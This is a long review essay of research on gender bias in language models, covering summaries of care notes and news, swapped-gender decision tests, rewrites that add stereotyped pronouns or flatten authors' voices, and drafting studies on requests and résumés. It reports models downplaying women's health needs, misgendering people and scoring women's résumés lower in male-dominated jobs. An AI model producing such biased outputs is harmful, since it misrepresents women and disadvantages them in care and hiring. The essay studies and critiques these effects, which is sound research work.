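In The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025), Google said its teams would examine the findings. It said Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, and that it expected the third generation, which was out by then, to do better. It also said it had never recommended Gemma for medical purposes.

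Google's point about versions is fair, because a result for one small model from 2024 is weak evidence about its successors. But Google's reply did not include a test to support its expectation that the new version will do better. Its point about medical use is weaker, because anyone can download Gemma and use it for case notes whether or not Google recommends this. Rickman told the newspaper that the models councils use are unknown, so nobody knows whether any council used Gemma. The headline therefore overstates his study's findings.

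Only Rickman is known to have repeated the Gemma result. He could not publish the real notes, so he used language models to write about 400 artificial ones and ran the same analysis on those. Gemma's summaries again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men and used "text" and "describe" more for women, and Llama 3's again showed no significant differences. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one set of notes, but this was not an independent replication, since the researcher, models and methods were the same.

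There is little evidence from other researchers. Rickman cites a 2025 preprint by Shan and colleagues in which Llama 3 also did better than Gemma when only the gender in a prompt changed. He also mentions a contrary finding of greater gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content. That finding is hard to trace because the source he cites is a general benchmark of news summaries.

### The news experiment

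Steen and Markert tried a similar approach on news articles in 2023. They tested seven models, now mainly of historical interest. Four were versions of BART and Pegasus, which are built for summarising, and three were Llama 2 chat models of different sizes. Each model summarised 13,660 altered articles in which half the people were male and half female, and another 13,660 in which everyone had the same gender.

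Gender made almost no difference to who appeared in the summaries. The odds of being mentioned differed between women and men by at most 4 per cent, and for most models the difference was small enough to be chance. The exceptions were one version of Pegasus, at 3 per cent, and the middle-sized Llama 2 model, at 4 per cent. The test with a deliberately biased prompt had shown that the measure could detect a large bias.

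This is compatible with Rickman's result because the two experiments measured different things. Steen and Markert measured whether a summary mentioned a person at all. A summary of a care note always mentions the person, so the question there is what it says about her. Steen and Markert also warn that news is an easy case. An article usually puts the most important facts first, so a summariser can do well by keeping the opening sentences, which leaves little room for gender to affect what it selects. Care notes have no such convention, and an important fact such as a fall may appear in the last line.

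The summaries did differ in other ways. In Steen and Markert's similarity test, about 62 per cent of the summaries by the BART model trained on BBC articles were closer to summaries of same-gender versions than to summaries of opposite-gender versions. For the Llama 2 models, the figure was 52 to 55 per cent. Without a gender effect, it would be about 50 per cent.

That BART model tended to describe women in powerful posts as the first to hold them. It wrote "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. These claims had no support in the articles, and they made it seem unusual for a woman to hold power. The phrases about women appeared only 23 times in thousands of summaries, and none of the other six models showed a similar pattern. A word count would probably have missed these phrases, since "first" is a common word in news.

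The difference was much larger in the names that models made up. Steen and Markert measured how far the male share of these names was from an even split, so a score of 0 means equal numbers of women and men, and 0.5 means all the names belong to one gender. The seven models scored between 0.31 and 0.44, so 81 to 94 per cent of the invented names were male. One of the Llama 2 models, for example, added 545 male names and 35 female ones.

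Many of these names belonged to politicians from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Sometimes a model used its training data to restore the real first name of someone whom Steen and Markert had renamed. If the altered article had made that person a woman, restoring the name misgendered her. Changing the surnames as well had only a limited effect on the scores. Care notes largely avoid this problem because Mrs Hall is unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

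The older summarisers also credited articles to journalists, mostly men, who had not written them. The BART model trained on BBC articles inserted the name of one columnist, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times. Steen and Markert suggest that making summaries more faithful to their sources would reduce this kind of bias, which seems right because the models added these names themselves.

### Newer models on the same articles

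*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the news experiment with eight more recent models. It is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, covering nine uses of language models, from medicine to translation. In the summary test, the models summarise one male and one female version of each of Steen and Markert's 683 articles, using one sentence for each version.

The table lists the results from best to worst overall score. In the three middle columns, lower is better. "Gendered words" measures imbalance between male and female words, "people mentioned" measures whether gender affected who appeared in the summary, and "invented names" measures how much the made-up names skew towards one gender. The overall score combines all three, and higher is better.

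| Model | Gendered words | People mentioned | Invented names | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 | 0.37 |
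| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The overall score compares each model with the average of the eight, so 0.5 means roughly average for this group, not half fair. A model's score would change if the other seven were different. Model size did not predict the score. A Llama model with three billion parameters scored best overall, ahead of both a smaller and a larger one.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the most even use of gendered words but the worst score for invented names. Mekky and colleagues treat the second result as a sign that the model is factually unreliable. That does not follow if they used Steen and Markert's formula, as they say they did. The formula measures the gender split among invented names, not how many there are, and its maximum is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 would score 0.5 whether it had invented one name or a hundred male names. A one-sentence summary has little room for extra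 names, so the number may well be small. This score is also the main reason the model's overall result is below average.

The scores for people mentioned need similar caution. The highest, 0.088 for o4-mini, would mean that the odds of being mentioned were 8.8 per cent higher for one gender. Steen and Markert had ten times as many articles for this measure, but the margin of error for one of their models still ran from 0 to 0.11. All eight of HALF's scores fall within that range, so they may be due to chance alone. HALF's pairs also give everyone in an article the same gender, so women and men never compete for space in the same summary.

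GPT-4.1's score of 0.126 for gendered words is harder to dismiss, since none of Steen and Markert's seven models scored above 0.07. Because the articles were balanced, the score suggests a split of about 63 to 37 between words for one gender and words for the other. HALF's three scores can suggest that a model treats women and men differently, but none of them shows which gender it favours.

In HALF, Mekky and colleagues treat bias in news summaries as a mild harm because readers can usually find the same news elsewhere, and they give it a third of the weight of bias in medical or legal decisions. Bias in a summary of a care note could do more harm, since the summary may be the only account of a woman's needs that a manager reads. HALF does not test such summaries, and its medical tests are multiple-choice exam questions.

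### Swapped-gender tests in 2026

In most of the swapped-gender experiments of 2026, models made a decision instead of writing a summary. No known published swapped-gender experiment covers summaries by that year's leading models in medicine, law or news.

In medicine, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests how models rank the urgency of emergency patients. It changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medical history the same. Like Rickman, it leaves out conditions tied to one sex, which removed 22 cases, including those related to pregnancy. It also includes a version that changes the gender but keeps the name, to help separate their effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that in earlier tests of emergency triage, swapping the gender changed the decisions of five commercial models in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of cases.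 Some of these changes would have happened even without the swap.

An experiment on heart disease is closer to Rickman's because it used real notes. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* took the notes of 50 hospital patients, swapped the gender in each and asked GPT-4o for possible diagnoses. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured against the patients' diagnoses when they left hospital, differed significantly by gender. The advantage over summary experiments is that there is a correct answer to compare with.

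Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (*Gender Bias in LLMs*, 2026) asked leading models how separated parents in a Czech legal case should divide their time with a child. The parents had gendered names in one version of the case and neutral labels in the other. Some models' answers appeared to depend on gender, but the researchers describe their results as preliminary and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

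In news, *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) asked six models whether statements were true or false, changing only the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8 and 23.6 per cent of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the versions compared. Five of the models leaned significantly in one direction. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate, but its verdicts changed about as often whichever two versions were compared. This looks more like general instability than a preference for one gender.

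These experiments show that gender alone can affect what a model concludes from a case, but they don't reliably predict how the same model would summarise it. Of the eight models in HALF, Llama 3.2 3B had the best overall score on news summaries but came last on medical questions and second to last on screening job applicants, in tests that varied both gender and ethnicity. GPT-4.1 came last on summaries but third on job applicants. A hospital that wants to know whether a model summarises women's and men's notes the same way would therefore have to test it on summaries.

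## Experiments that compare a text before and after a model rewrites it

Researchers can also look for bias by comparing a model's output with its source text, rather than with another output as in swapped-gender experiments. This suits rewrites especially well, because a rewrite should keep all the content of its source. A summary has to leave something out, and a draft written from a short request has no source text.

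In these experiments, models rarely changed a gender stated in the text, but they often added one when the text stated none. They also made different authors' writing more similar in style, which made it harder to tell whether a woman or a man had written a text. It is less clear whether this harms women or protects them.

### Changes to the people in a text

In March 2026, Kotek and colleagues published ProText, a collection of 640 short texts for testing how models handle gender. A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote them, mostly as messages, emails and notes of about 66 words. Each writer had instructions on how to refer to the main person (by name, job, title or family relationship) and which pronoun to use ("he", "she", "they" or none). Some combinations went against stereotype, such as a firefighter called "she". The writers could use slang,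 sarcasm and run-on sentences, so the texts are more like real messages than the fixed sentence patterns in many older tests.

Under the ProText rule, a model may use pronouns that match the gender cues in the source text, use "they", or use no pronouns. It may not add a gendered pronoun that the source text lacks, or change a gendered noun or pronoun to a different gender.

Kotek and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025. Each model rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to be more humorous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then recorded which pronouns each rewrite used for the main person, and the researchers checked its answers by hand. They found that only 43 per cent of the rewrites in which Claude had found no pronoun for that person really had none.

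When the source text used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person less than 5 per cent of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a stereotypical gender, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor became "he". For nouns without a strong gender stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". This fits the suggestion that models treat men as the default, although Gadhia and colleagues found that a newer model wrote about women at a higher rate than their share in employment figures.

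The models also assigned a gender to some writers. In one text, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and can't wait "to call her my wife". In Gemini's humorous version, Kelsey has agreed "to make an honest man out of me". The source text never gives the writer's gender, so if a woman wrote it, the rewrite has turned her into a man and hidden that she is marrying a woman. Kotek and colleagues found this and other mistakes outside their main test, such as changing "salesperson" to "salesman", in 2.2 per cent of the data.

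The rule is hard to apply to titles and family words, where the models broke it most often. In one text, the writer called Mrs. Thompson "they", and GPT-4o changed this to "she", which is an error if Mrs. Thompson uses "they". But if the text had no pronoun for her, adding "she" would hardly misrepresent her, because "Mrs." already indicates a woman. The results for jobs are therefore better evidence of stereotyping, although the models broke the rule less often there.

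The rule also lets a model replace "he" or "she" with "they". The models did this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job, or when the job had no clear stereotype. The three published examples are all men: a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. If models do the same to women, a rewrite could pass the test while changing a female firefighter to "they" and keeping a female nurse as "she", and readers would see fewer women in jobs that men dominate. Kotek and colleagues acknowledge that some people would regard the change as misgendering, but they do not report how often the models made it.

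The choice of prompts probably raised the rates of gendering. Kotek and colleagues expected the journalistic style to encourage pronouns because it turns a first-person message into a report about someone. Correcting spelling would give a model far fewer chances to add a gender. They also designed the collection for summaries but did not test them.

Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have worked to remove the errors covered by existing tests, which mostly involve jobs and stated pronouns, and that the improvement has not carried over to texts that do not specify gender. This would explain the pattern, but an experiment on finished models cannot confirm it.

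### How much evidence of an author's gender survives

A text's style can also reveal its writer's gender. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much of this evidence remains after a rewrite. They trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into groups) to tell women's texts from men's, using only original texts. They then tested the classifiers on other originals and on rewrites of those originals by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as to fix the grammar, rephrase the text or make it clearer.

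The average F1 score for gender fell from 0.694 on the originals to 0.623 on the rewrites. Random guessing scored 0.495.

F1 combines two ways of being right. Suppose a classifier reads 100 texts by women and 100 by men. It labels 80 of them as women's, and 60 of those labels are correct. Its precision for women is the share of its "woman" labels that are correct, 60/80 or 0.75. Its recall is the share of the women's texts that it found, 60/100 or 0.60. The formula is:

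> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For women this gives 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.73 for men. The classifier's score is the average of the two, 0.70. This classifier labelled 140 of the 200 texts correctly, also 70 per cent. So a fall from 0.694 to 0.623 roughly means that the classifiers went from seven correct guesses in ten to a little over six.

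Sourati and colleagues tested five other traits in the same way. The last column of the table shows each drop in score divided by the original score's margin above chance.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
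| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

By this measure, rewriting obscured gender less than any of the other traits. The classifiers lost about a third of their advantage over chance in identifying gender.

The texts with gender labels are speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, from the 43rd Congress to the 114th (1873 to 2017). For each member, Sourati and colleagues took the longest speeches, up to about 4,000 words. Politicians' speeches are formal, and staff often write them, so the results may not apply to a woman's email or her account of her own life.

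The dates of the speeches are another problem. No woman served in Congress before 1917, and Sourati and colleagues balanced the sample by sex, party and age group but do not mention balancing it by date. If the men's speeches are older on average, the classifiers may have learned partly to tell older English from modern English. Rewriting would then lower the score by modernising the older speeches, whether or not it removed signs of gender.

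### What it means for a rewrite to look male

Among speeches that the classifiers had labelled correctly before GPT-3.5 rewrote them, they also mislabelled more women as men afterwards than men as women. This shift towards men had a Cohen's d of 0.37, a measure that divides a difference by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The shifts towards Democrats (1.35) and older speakers (1.09) were much stronger. The dates of the speeches do not obviously explain the shift towards men, since the women's speeches are probably more recent and modernising a speech should therefore make it look more like a woman's.

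Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewrites often align with the style of older, male and politically liberal authors. For gender, this conclusion may be too strong, because a classifier has to label every text "woman" or "man". If a rewrite removes the features that mark women's speeches, the classifier may label it "man" even though the model added nothing masculine.

Their word counts give some support to this reading. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did (Cohen's d = 0.25). After rewriting, the difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer significant. Women also used more social words, such as words about family, friends and helping, but this difference shrank less, from 0.36 to 0.28.

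A classifier's tendency to label rewrites as men's is hard to interpret. Suppose women's speeches average 40 on some scale of style and men's average 60. If rewriting moves every text to 60, women end up sounding like men, and the average man sounds the same as before. If it moves every text to 80, women and men both end up sounding like the model, though the women's texts have moved further. A classifier trained on the originals would label the rewrites as men's in both cases. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how far women's and men's texts each move and where they end up.

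### The loss of an author's voice

Van Nuenen measured this kind of change in the voice of personal stories, but he did not record the authors' gender, so his results cannot show whether women lose more of their voice than men.

The 300 stories averaged 244 words and included oral history transcripts, written recollections and Reddit posts. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model only to rewrite the story, another to improve it while preserving its meaning, and the third to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

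Here are some of his 13 measures, averaged over the three models, when the prompt asked for an improvement but did not mention voice.

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns, such as "I" | −9% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| Average word length | +9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
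| Dashes | +326% |

To compare the prompts, van Nuenen calculated Cohen's d for each measure and averaged the sizes, ignoring whether the measure rose or fell. The average was 1.11 when the prompt asked only for an improvement and 0.76, or 32 per cent lower, when it also asked the model to preserve the author's voice. The smaller shift is still close to the conventional threshold for a large one. The measures moved in the same direction under both prompts in 85 per cent of cases.

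Asking the model to keep the writer's voice roughly halved the changes in emotion words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10 to 15 per cent. A woman who makes this request can therefore expect less embellishment, but the model will still remove many of her pronouns and function words.

Claude's ordinary improvements made the stories more alike on 78 per cent of the 58 style features that Van Nuenen examined. When the prompt asked Claude to preserve the author's voice, the figure rose to 95 per cent. In one story, the author asks a stranger online if they are okay, and gives a love of keeping people happy as the reason. Claude's version adds feelings that the original did not mention, with the sentence "Something inside me shifted" and a description of a "deep, almost instinctive need".

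The rewrites also explained events differently, with fewer causal words such as "because" and more phrases such as "looking back". Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the loss of causal words by only 17 per cent. This loss matters in an account of why a woman left a job or a marriage, because her reasons may be what she most wants the reader to understand.

The style changed so much that a program could rarely match a rewrite to its source among the 300 stories. It succeeded for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) reports a similar effect in personal messages, where rewriting made it substantially harder to tell who had written them, although people who wrote about distinctive topics could still largely be identified by topic. The same probably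 applies to gender, since a message about a woman's pregnancy still identifies her as a woman even though a rewrite may hide her style.

All editing changes a text somewhat, and van Nuenen did not compare the models with human editors. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) offers a partial comparison. When people revised their own writing, they made much smaller changes, and the direction of those changes varied from person to person. Models altered both the style and the argument, and roughly doubled the amount of positive and negative emotional language. This may help explain why women's greater use of negative words faded in Sourati and colleagues' rewrites, since women's texts no longer stand out if a model adds emotional language to everyone's.

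In Van Nuenen's comparison of sources, contractions fell most in the transcripts of speech, less in the Reddit posts and hardly at all in the written recollections, which were already fairly formal. Models seem to change a text more when it is further from their usual style. If so, whichever of women or men write less formally in a particular setting would lose more of their voice there. Repeating the experiment with stories by writers of known gender would test this.

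### Noise or information about the sender

A rewrite that removes typing errors and careless phrasing may help readers understand the author better, but they will understand her less well if it removes the signs of how angry or frightened she is. Both changes make texts more uniform, so researchers can't tell them apart by measuring style.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tried to separate them. They used tweets, online comments, requests and short essays that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, politeness and distress. Four small open models polished each message. Chen and Chen also trained a language model to estimate the human ratings from the text alone, and gave it both the originals and the polished versions. They then calculated how much of each signal remained:

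> retention = (correlation of estimates with human ratings, polished messages) / (correlation of estimates with human ratings, original messages)

For example, the estimates of hostility correlated with the human ratings at 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 on the versions that Llama-3.1-8B had polished, a retention of 42 per cent (0.345 / 0.830).

As a control, Chen and Chen had software translate the messages into German and back. This rewords a text without trying to improve it.

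| Method | Tokens changed | Hostility kept | Politeness kept | Distress kept | Topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% | 98% |
| Translation and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% | 99% |

The rewrites preserved the topic almost perfectly in every case, which shows again that a text can keep its subject matter and lose much of what it conveys about its author. Llama removed 95 per cent of the variation in the hostility estimates that matched the human ratings but only 11 per cent of the rest, so it removed more than noise. Qwen3-14B did much better, mainly because it changed less, so polishing does not inevitably cause a heavy loss.

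Messages seemed more distressed after Llama polished them, but the increase was greater for calm writers (0.61 standard deviations) than for distressed ones (0.27). This narrowed the gap between the two groups, so someone deciding which messages need an urgent reply would find it harder to pick out the people in most trouble.

Chen and Chen also asked whether readers could adjust to polished text. They call a loss that a reader can learn to undo a "shift". For instance, if a model made every message a little more polite, a reader who knew this could still rank the messages correctly. They call a loss that no reader can undo a "collapse", which happens when a model turns a calm message and an angry one into nearly the same text. After they retrained their reader on polished messages, it recovered 39 per cent of the lost signal for hostility, 54 per cent for politeness and none for distress.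 Most of the loss of hostility was therefore a collapse, at least for a reader of this kind.

Chen and Chen did not test for the author's gender or signs of it, and their readers were models rather than people. Their method still exposes a gap in Sourati and colleagues' experiment, which, as Chen and Chen point out, tested rewrites with classifiers trained only on originals. Some of the fall from 0.694 to 0.623 could be a shift, in which case classifiers trained on rewrites would recover part of it. The lean towards "man" might also shrink, because a classifier trained on equal numbers of rewrites of texts by women and men would be less likely to favour either.

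Chen and Chen, like van Nuenen, tried the simplest remedy, asking the models to keep the tone. One model did, but mostly by leaving the messages unchanged, and another changed the tone anyway. Chen and Chen argue that a model cannot distinguish careless wording from wording that expresses anger, because both can contain the same swear words and exclamation marks.

### Whether losing gender cues helps or harms women

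Sourati and colleagues call the cues in an author's style "double-edged" because they help express who the author is but can also expose her to discrimination or surveillance.

If a reader takes a complaint less seriously because it sounds like a woman's, a rewrite that hides her gender could lead the reader to judge it more fairly. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) studies rewriting text to hide its author's identity, because style can reveal it even when the content does not. Chen and Chen also mention privacy as a benefit of polishing.

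However, hiding gender in the style protects writers only when the reader does not already know it, as with an anonymous job application, and most emails carry the sender's name. Sourati and colleagues' classifiers also still detected gender in the rewrites better than chance. If much of the drop in accuracy occurred because the rewrites differ from the classifiers' training text, software trained on polished text would detect gender better, and the protection would weaken as polishing became common.

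The counterargument is that hiding a woman's style leaves the prejudice in place and makes her adapt to it. She gets a fair hearing only by sounding like people readers already respect. Women who write without a model's help may then stand out more. Sourati and colleagues raise a similar concern about hiring, where employers may favour applicants whose AI-assisted writing meets their expectations over those who write more distinctively.

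The evidence of this process is stronger for varieties of English than for gender. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 rewrites by five models of texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The meaning mostly survived, but the models removed 71.5 per cent of the politeness expressions typical of these varieties, changing "Kindly" to "Please", for example. That was nearly twice the rate for distinctive vocabulary. The rewrites clearly moved the texts towards a more dominant form of English. For women, the main evidence is the small lean towards "man" in speeches to Congress, which could also mean that everyone's writing moved towards the model's own style.

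Each argument may be right for different kinds of text. An employer reading an anonymous job application mostly needs to know what the applicant can do, and signs of her gender add little. In an interview about a woman's care or a complaint about harassment, the way she expresses fear or anger may tell the reader how serious the problem is. Women's greater use of negative-emotion words was one of the differences that faded when models rewrote texts in Sourati and colleagues' study, so a model that hides a woman's gender might also hide some of her distress. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

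An experiment could test much of the disagreement. Researchers would collect real texts by women and men that require a decision, such as complaints to a public service, and have a model polish them. They would then randomly assign each reader to see either the original or the polished version, with or without the author's name, and record what the reader decides. If losing gender cues protects women, polishing should narrow any gap in how readers treat women's and men's unnamed complaints. If the gap stays the same, or if readers give less help to women with urgent problems, the protection is not worth much.

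The researchers should include versions edited by a human, to separate the model's effect from the effect of better writing. They should also train classifiers on the polished texts and measure how far women's and men's styles each moved. They should show the polished texts to the people who wrote the originals, without telling them what to look for, and ask whether anything important is missing and whether they would put their names to the polished versions.

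## Experiments in which a model drafts text for women or about them

In a drafting experiment, a model writes a new text from a short request, for a cover letter, for example. It has to supply most of the content, which leaves more room for assumptions about gender than rewriting a finished text does. Researchers have found that drafts can vary with the style of the request and the gender of the person described. Some of these differences disadvantage women, and others disadvantage men.

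### Requests worded in a style more common among women

In *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field tested whether people get a different document when they ask for it in a style more common among women. According to the research they draw on, women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words such as "we" and "our", while men on average are more direct and use "I" and "my" more. Many people write in the style more common among the other gender, and the results would apply to them too.

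The experiment began with 427 real requests from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Of these, 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 reworded each request once in each style. One pair reads "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model then answered both versions. All four models were already old when the study came out in August 2026.

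For emails and job applications, requests written in the women's style generally produced drafts that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's drafts for these requests were also less formal. Resignation letters showed few differences, but 27 requests are too few to detect small ones. Van Koevering and Field also describe the drafts as shorter, but the number of words differed significantly in only one of the twelve combinations of model and document, GPT-4's emails.

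The differences were consistent but small, as these averages for GPT-4 show. The reading levels come from a second experiment with the same two styles.

| GPT-4's drafts | Women's style | Men's style |
|---|---|---|
| Formality score, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Formality score, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Reading level in US school grades, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Reading level in US school grades, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

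Many readers prefer a plain email, so the plainer draft is not necessarily the worse one. Van Koevering and Field worry, however, that plainer documents will make women look less competent at work. As a preliminary check, they had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters and judge which author seemed more competent. It chose the draft from the men's-style request 25 times and the one from the women's-style request 11 times. It rated 67 pairs as ties, and two answers were unusable. This gives their concern some support, though GPT-4 preferred neither author in most pairs.

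Part of the difference may also come from text outside the document. In the example above, GPT-4 began its reply to the second request by saying that it would be happy to help and suggesting a basic structure, then gave the email. If the scores covered the whole reply, remarks like these would make the reply look less formal without changing the email that the user sends.

### Whether the models were only copying the style

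The models may simply have mirrored the requests, answering a chatty request in a chatty way, so Van Koevering and Field checked for this with GPT-4. They measured how well a feature of the request, such as its readability, predicted the same feature of the draft, using R², the share of the variation among drafts that the requests account for. For complexity in emails, R² was at most 0.11, and the highest value for any kind of document was 0.34. They also counted the hedges and other features that had carried over into the drafts. Emails answering women's-style requests averaged 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for men's-style requests, but the carried-over features explained only part of the difference in complexity, and only for some measures.

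They conclude that simple mirroring cannot explain the results. The low R² values are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the difference to be explained is also small. If two equal groups of drafts differ by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference, the grouping accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. The formality of the requests accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in the formality of the emails, which is in principle enough to produce a gap of this size. A better test would compare pairs of requests that differ in style but are equally formal.

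Politeness is stronger evidence against mirroring. The women's-style requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the men's-style ones, but the drafts were about equally polite. GPT-4 apparently matched each letter's politeness to the kind of letter it was writing, which suggests that it could do the same for formality.

Van Koevering and Field also added an instruction to sign the document with a common woman's or man's name. The names had no significant effect on any measure of complexity or style, but the wording of the request again did, so a test that only swapped the names would have found no significant effect.

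To see how Llama 3.2 3B represents these cues, the researchers examined its activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its 28 layers produces from the text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that each predict one fact from those numbers. The probes were most accurate at the fifth layer, where one identified the style of the request with 98.8 per cent accuracy and another identified the gender of the name at the end with 71.7 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give about 50 per cent for each.

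Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat the style as a stand-in for gender, but the probes don't show this. A score of 98.8 per cent is unsurprising when one version is full of phrases such as "sort of" and "don't you think?", and it shows only that the model detects the style. The same layer can also hold information about style and gender without connecting them. Van Koevering and Field infer that the model stores the style and the gender of the name largely separately, which counts against the idea. A direct test would be to train a probe to tell women's names from men's and see whether it could also tell the two styles apart.

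They then tried to change the model's style by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model writes. Here the numbers represented the average difference between the two styles. A moderate push towards the women's style produced hesitant text with phrases such as "I'm not sure if". An equal push the other way produced formatting errors and stray place names rather than direct, confident prose. Stronger pushes in either direction left the model repeating a few words. The activations that carry the style evidently also carry information the model needs to write coherently, so a developer could not easily remove the style without losing that information too.

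The study's largest weakness is how it reworded the requests. Three people rated how realistic the requests were on a scale from 1 to 5. Real requests scored 4.37 and the men's-style versions 4.33, but the women's-style versions scored only 3.35, so the models may have reacted partly to odd requests. One user, for example, asked for a better cover letter for a sailing instructor. The men's-style version of this request has 18 words, and the women's-style version has 64, including "We really should focus on bringing out her passion for the water". The women's-style version also made the instructor a woman, though the original request did not give the instructor's gender.

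Real differences in wording are likely to be subtler than those in the study. Tag questions appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences in WildChat, while the women's-style emails had about one for every two requests. The study shows that models can respond to such wording when it is frequent. To find out what models write for women, researchers would need requests for the same document written by real women and men.

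### Résumés for women and men

In the largest recent drafting experiment, researchers told models the person's gender explicitly. The study, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had registered the plan two years earlier in Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Registration committed them in advance to measuring gender differences in the résumés and in how models screen them, which made it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

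Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, or 60 for each model and occupation. The researchers changed only the applicant's gender in the request. The models then rated the applicants and suggested salaries. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the models more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties in the women's résumés, qualities that seldom lead to promotion.

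The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender from the résumés, then trained a classifier to tell which ones the models had written for women. It was right 81 per cent of the time. Hiding an applicant's name would therefore not hide her gender from software that had learned the pattern. The models had introduced the remaining signs of gender, whereas the rewriting that Sourati and colleagues studied removed some of the evidence of a speaker's gender.

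Averaged over all 98 occupations, women and men received almost the same ratings. But women scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than about one job in ten, and higher by a similar margin where women hold more than 80 per cent of jobs. An auditor who checks only the average can miss such differences. For example, a hypothetical model that took 2.7 per cent off women's scores for roofing jobs and added 2.7 per cent to their scores for nursery jobs would have an average gap of zero, but it would be unfair to female roofers and male nursery workers. In SMC España's collection of outside experts' reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that this cancelling explains why earlier studies disagreed.

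A small difference in scores can matter more when an employer interviews only applicants who score above a cut-off. In a simulation, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening for jobs in the most male-dominated occupations.

Antipov reports that the models showed bias both when drafting résumés and when scoring them. They scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the wording chosen in drafting also affected the scores. When the models had detailed information about a person's education and experience, they wrote more similar résumés for women and men, but the bias in scoring remained. A woman who gives a model her full record can therefore probably get a fairer draft, but she has no such control over how an employer's model will score it.

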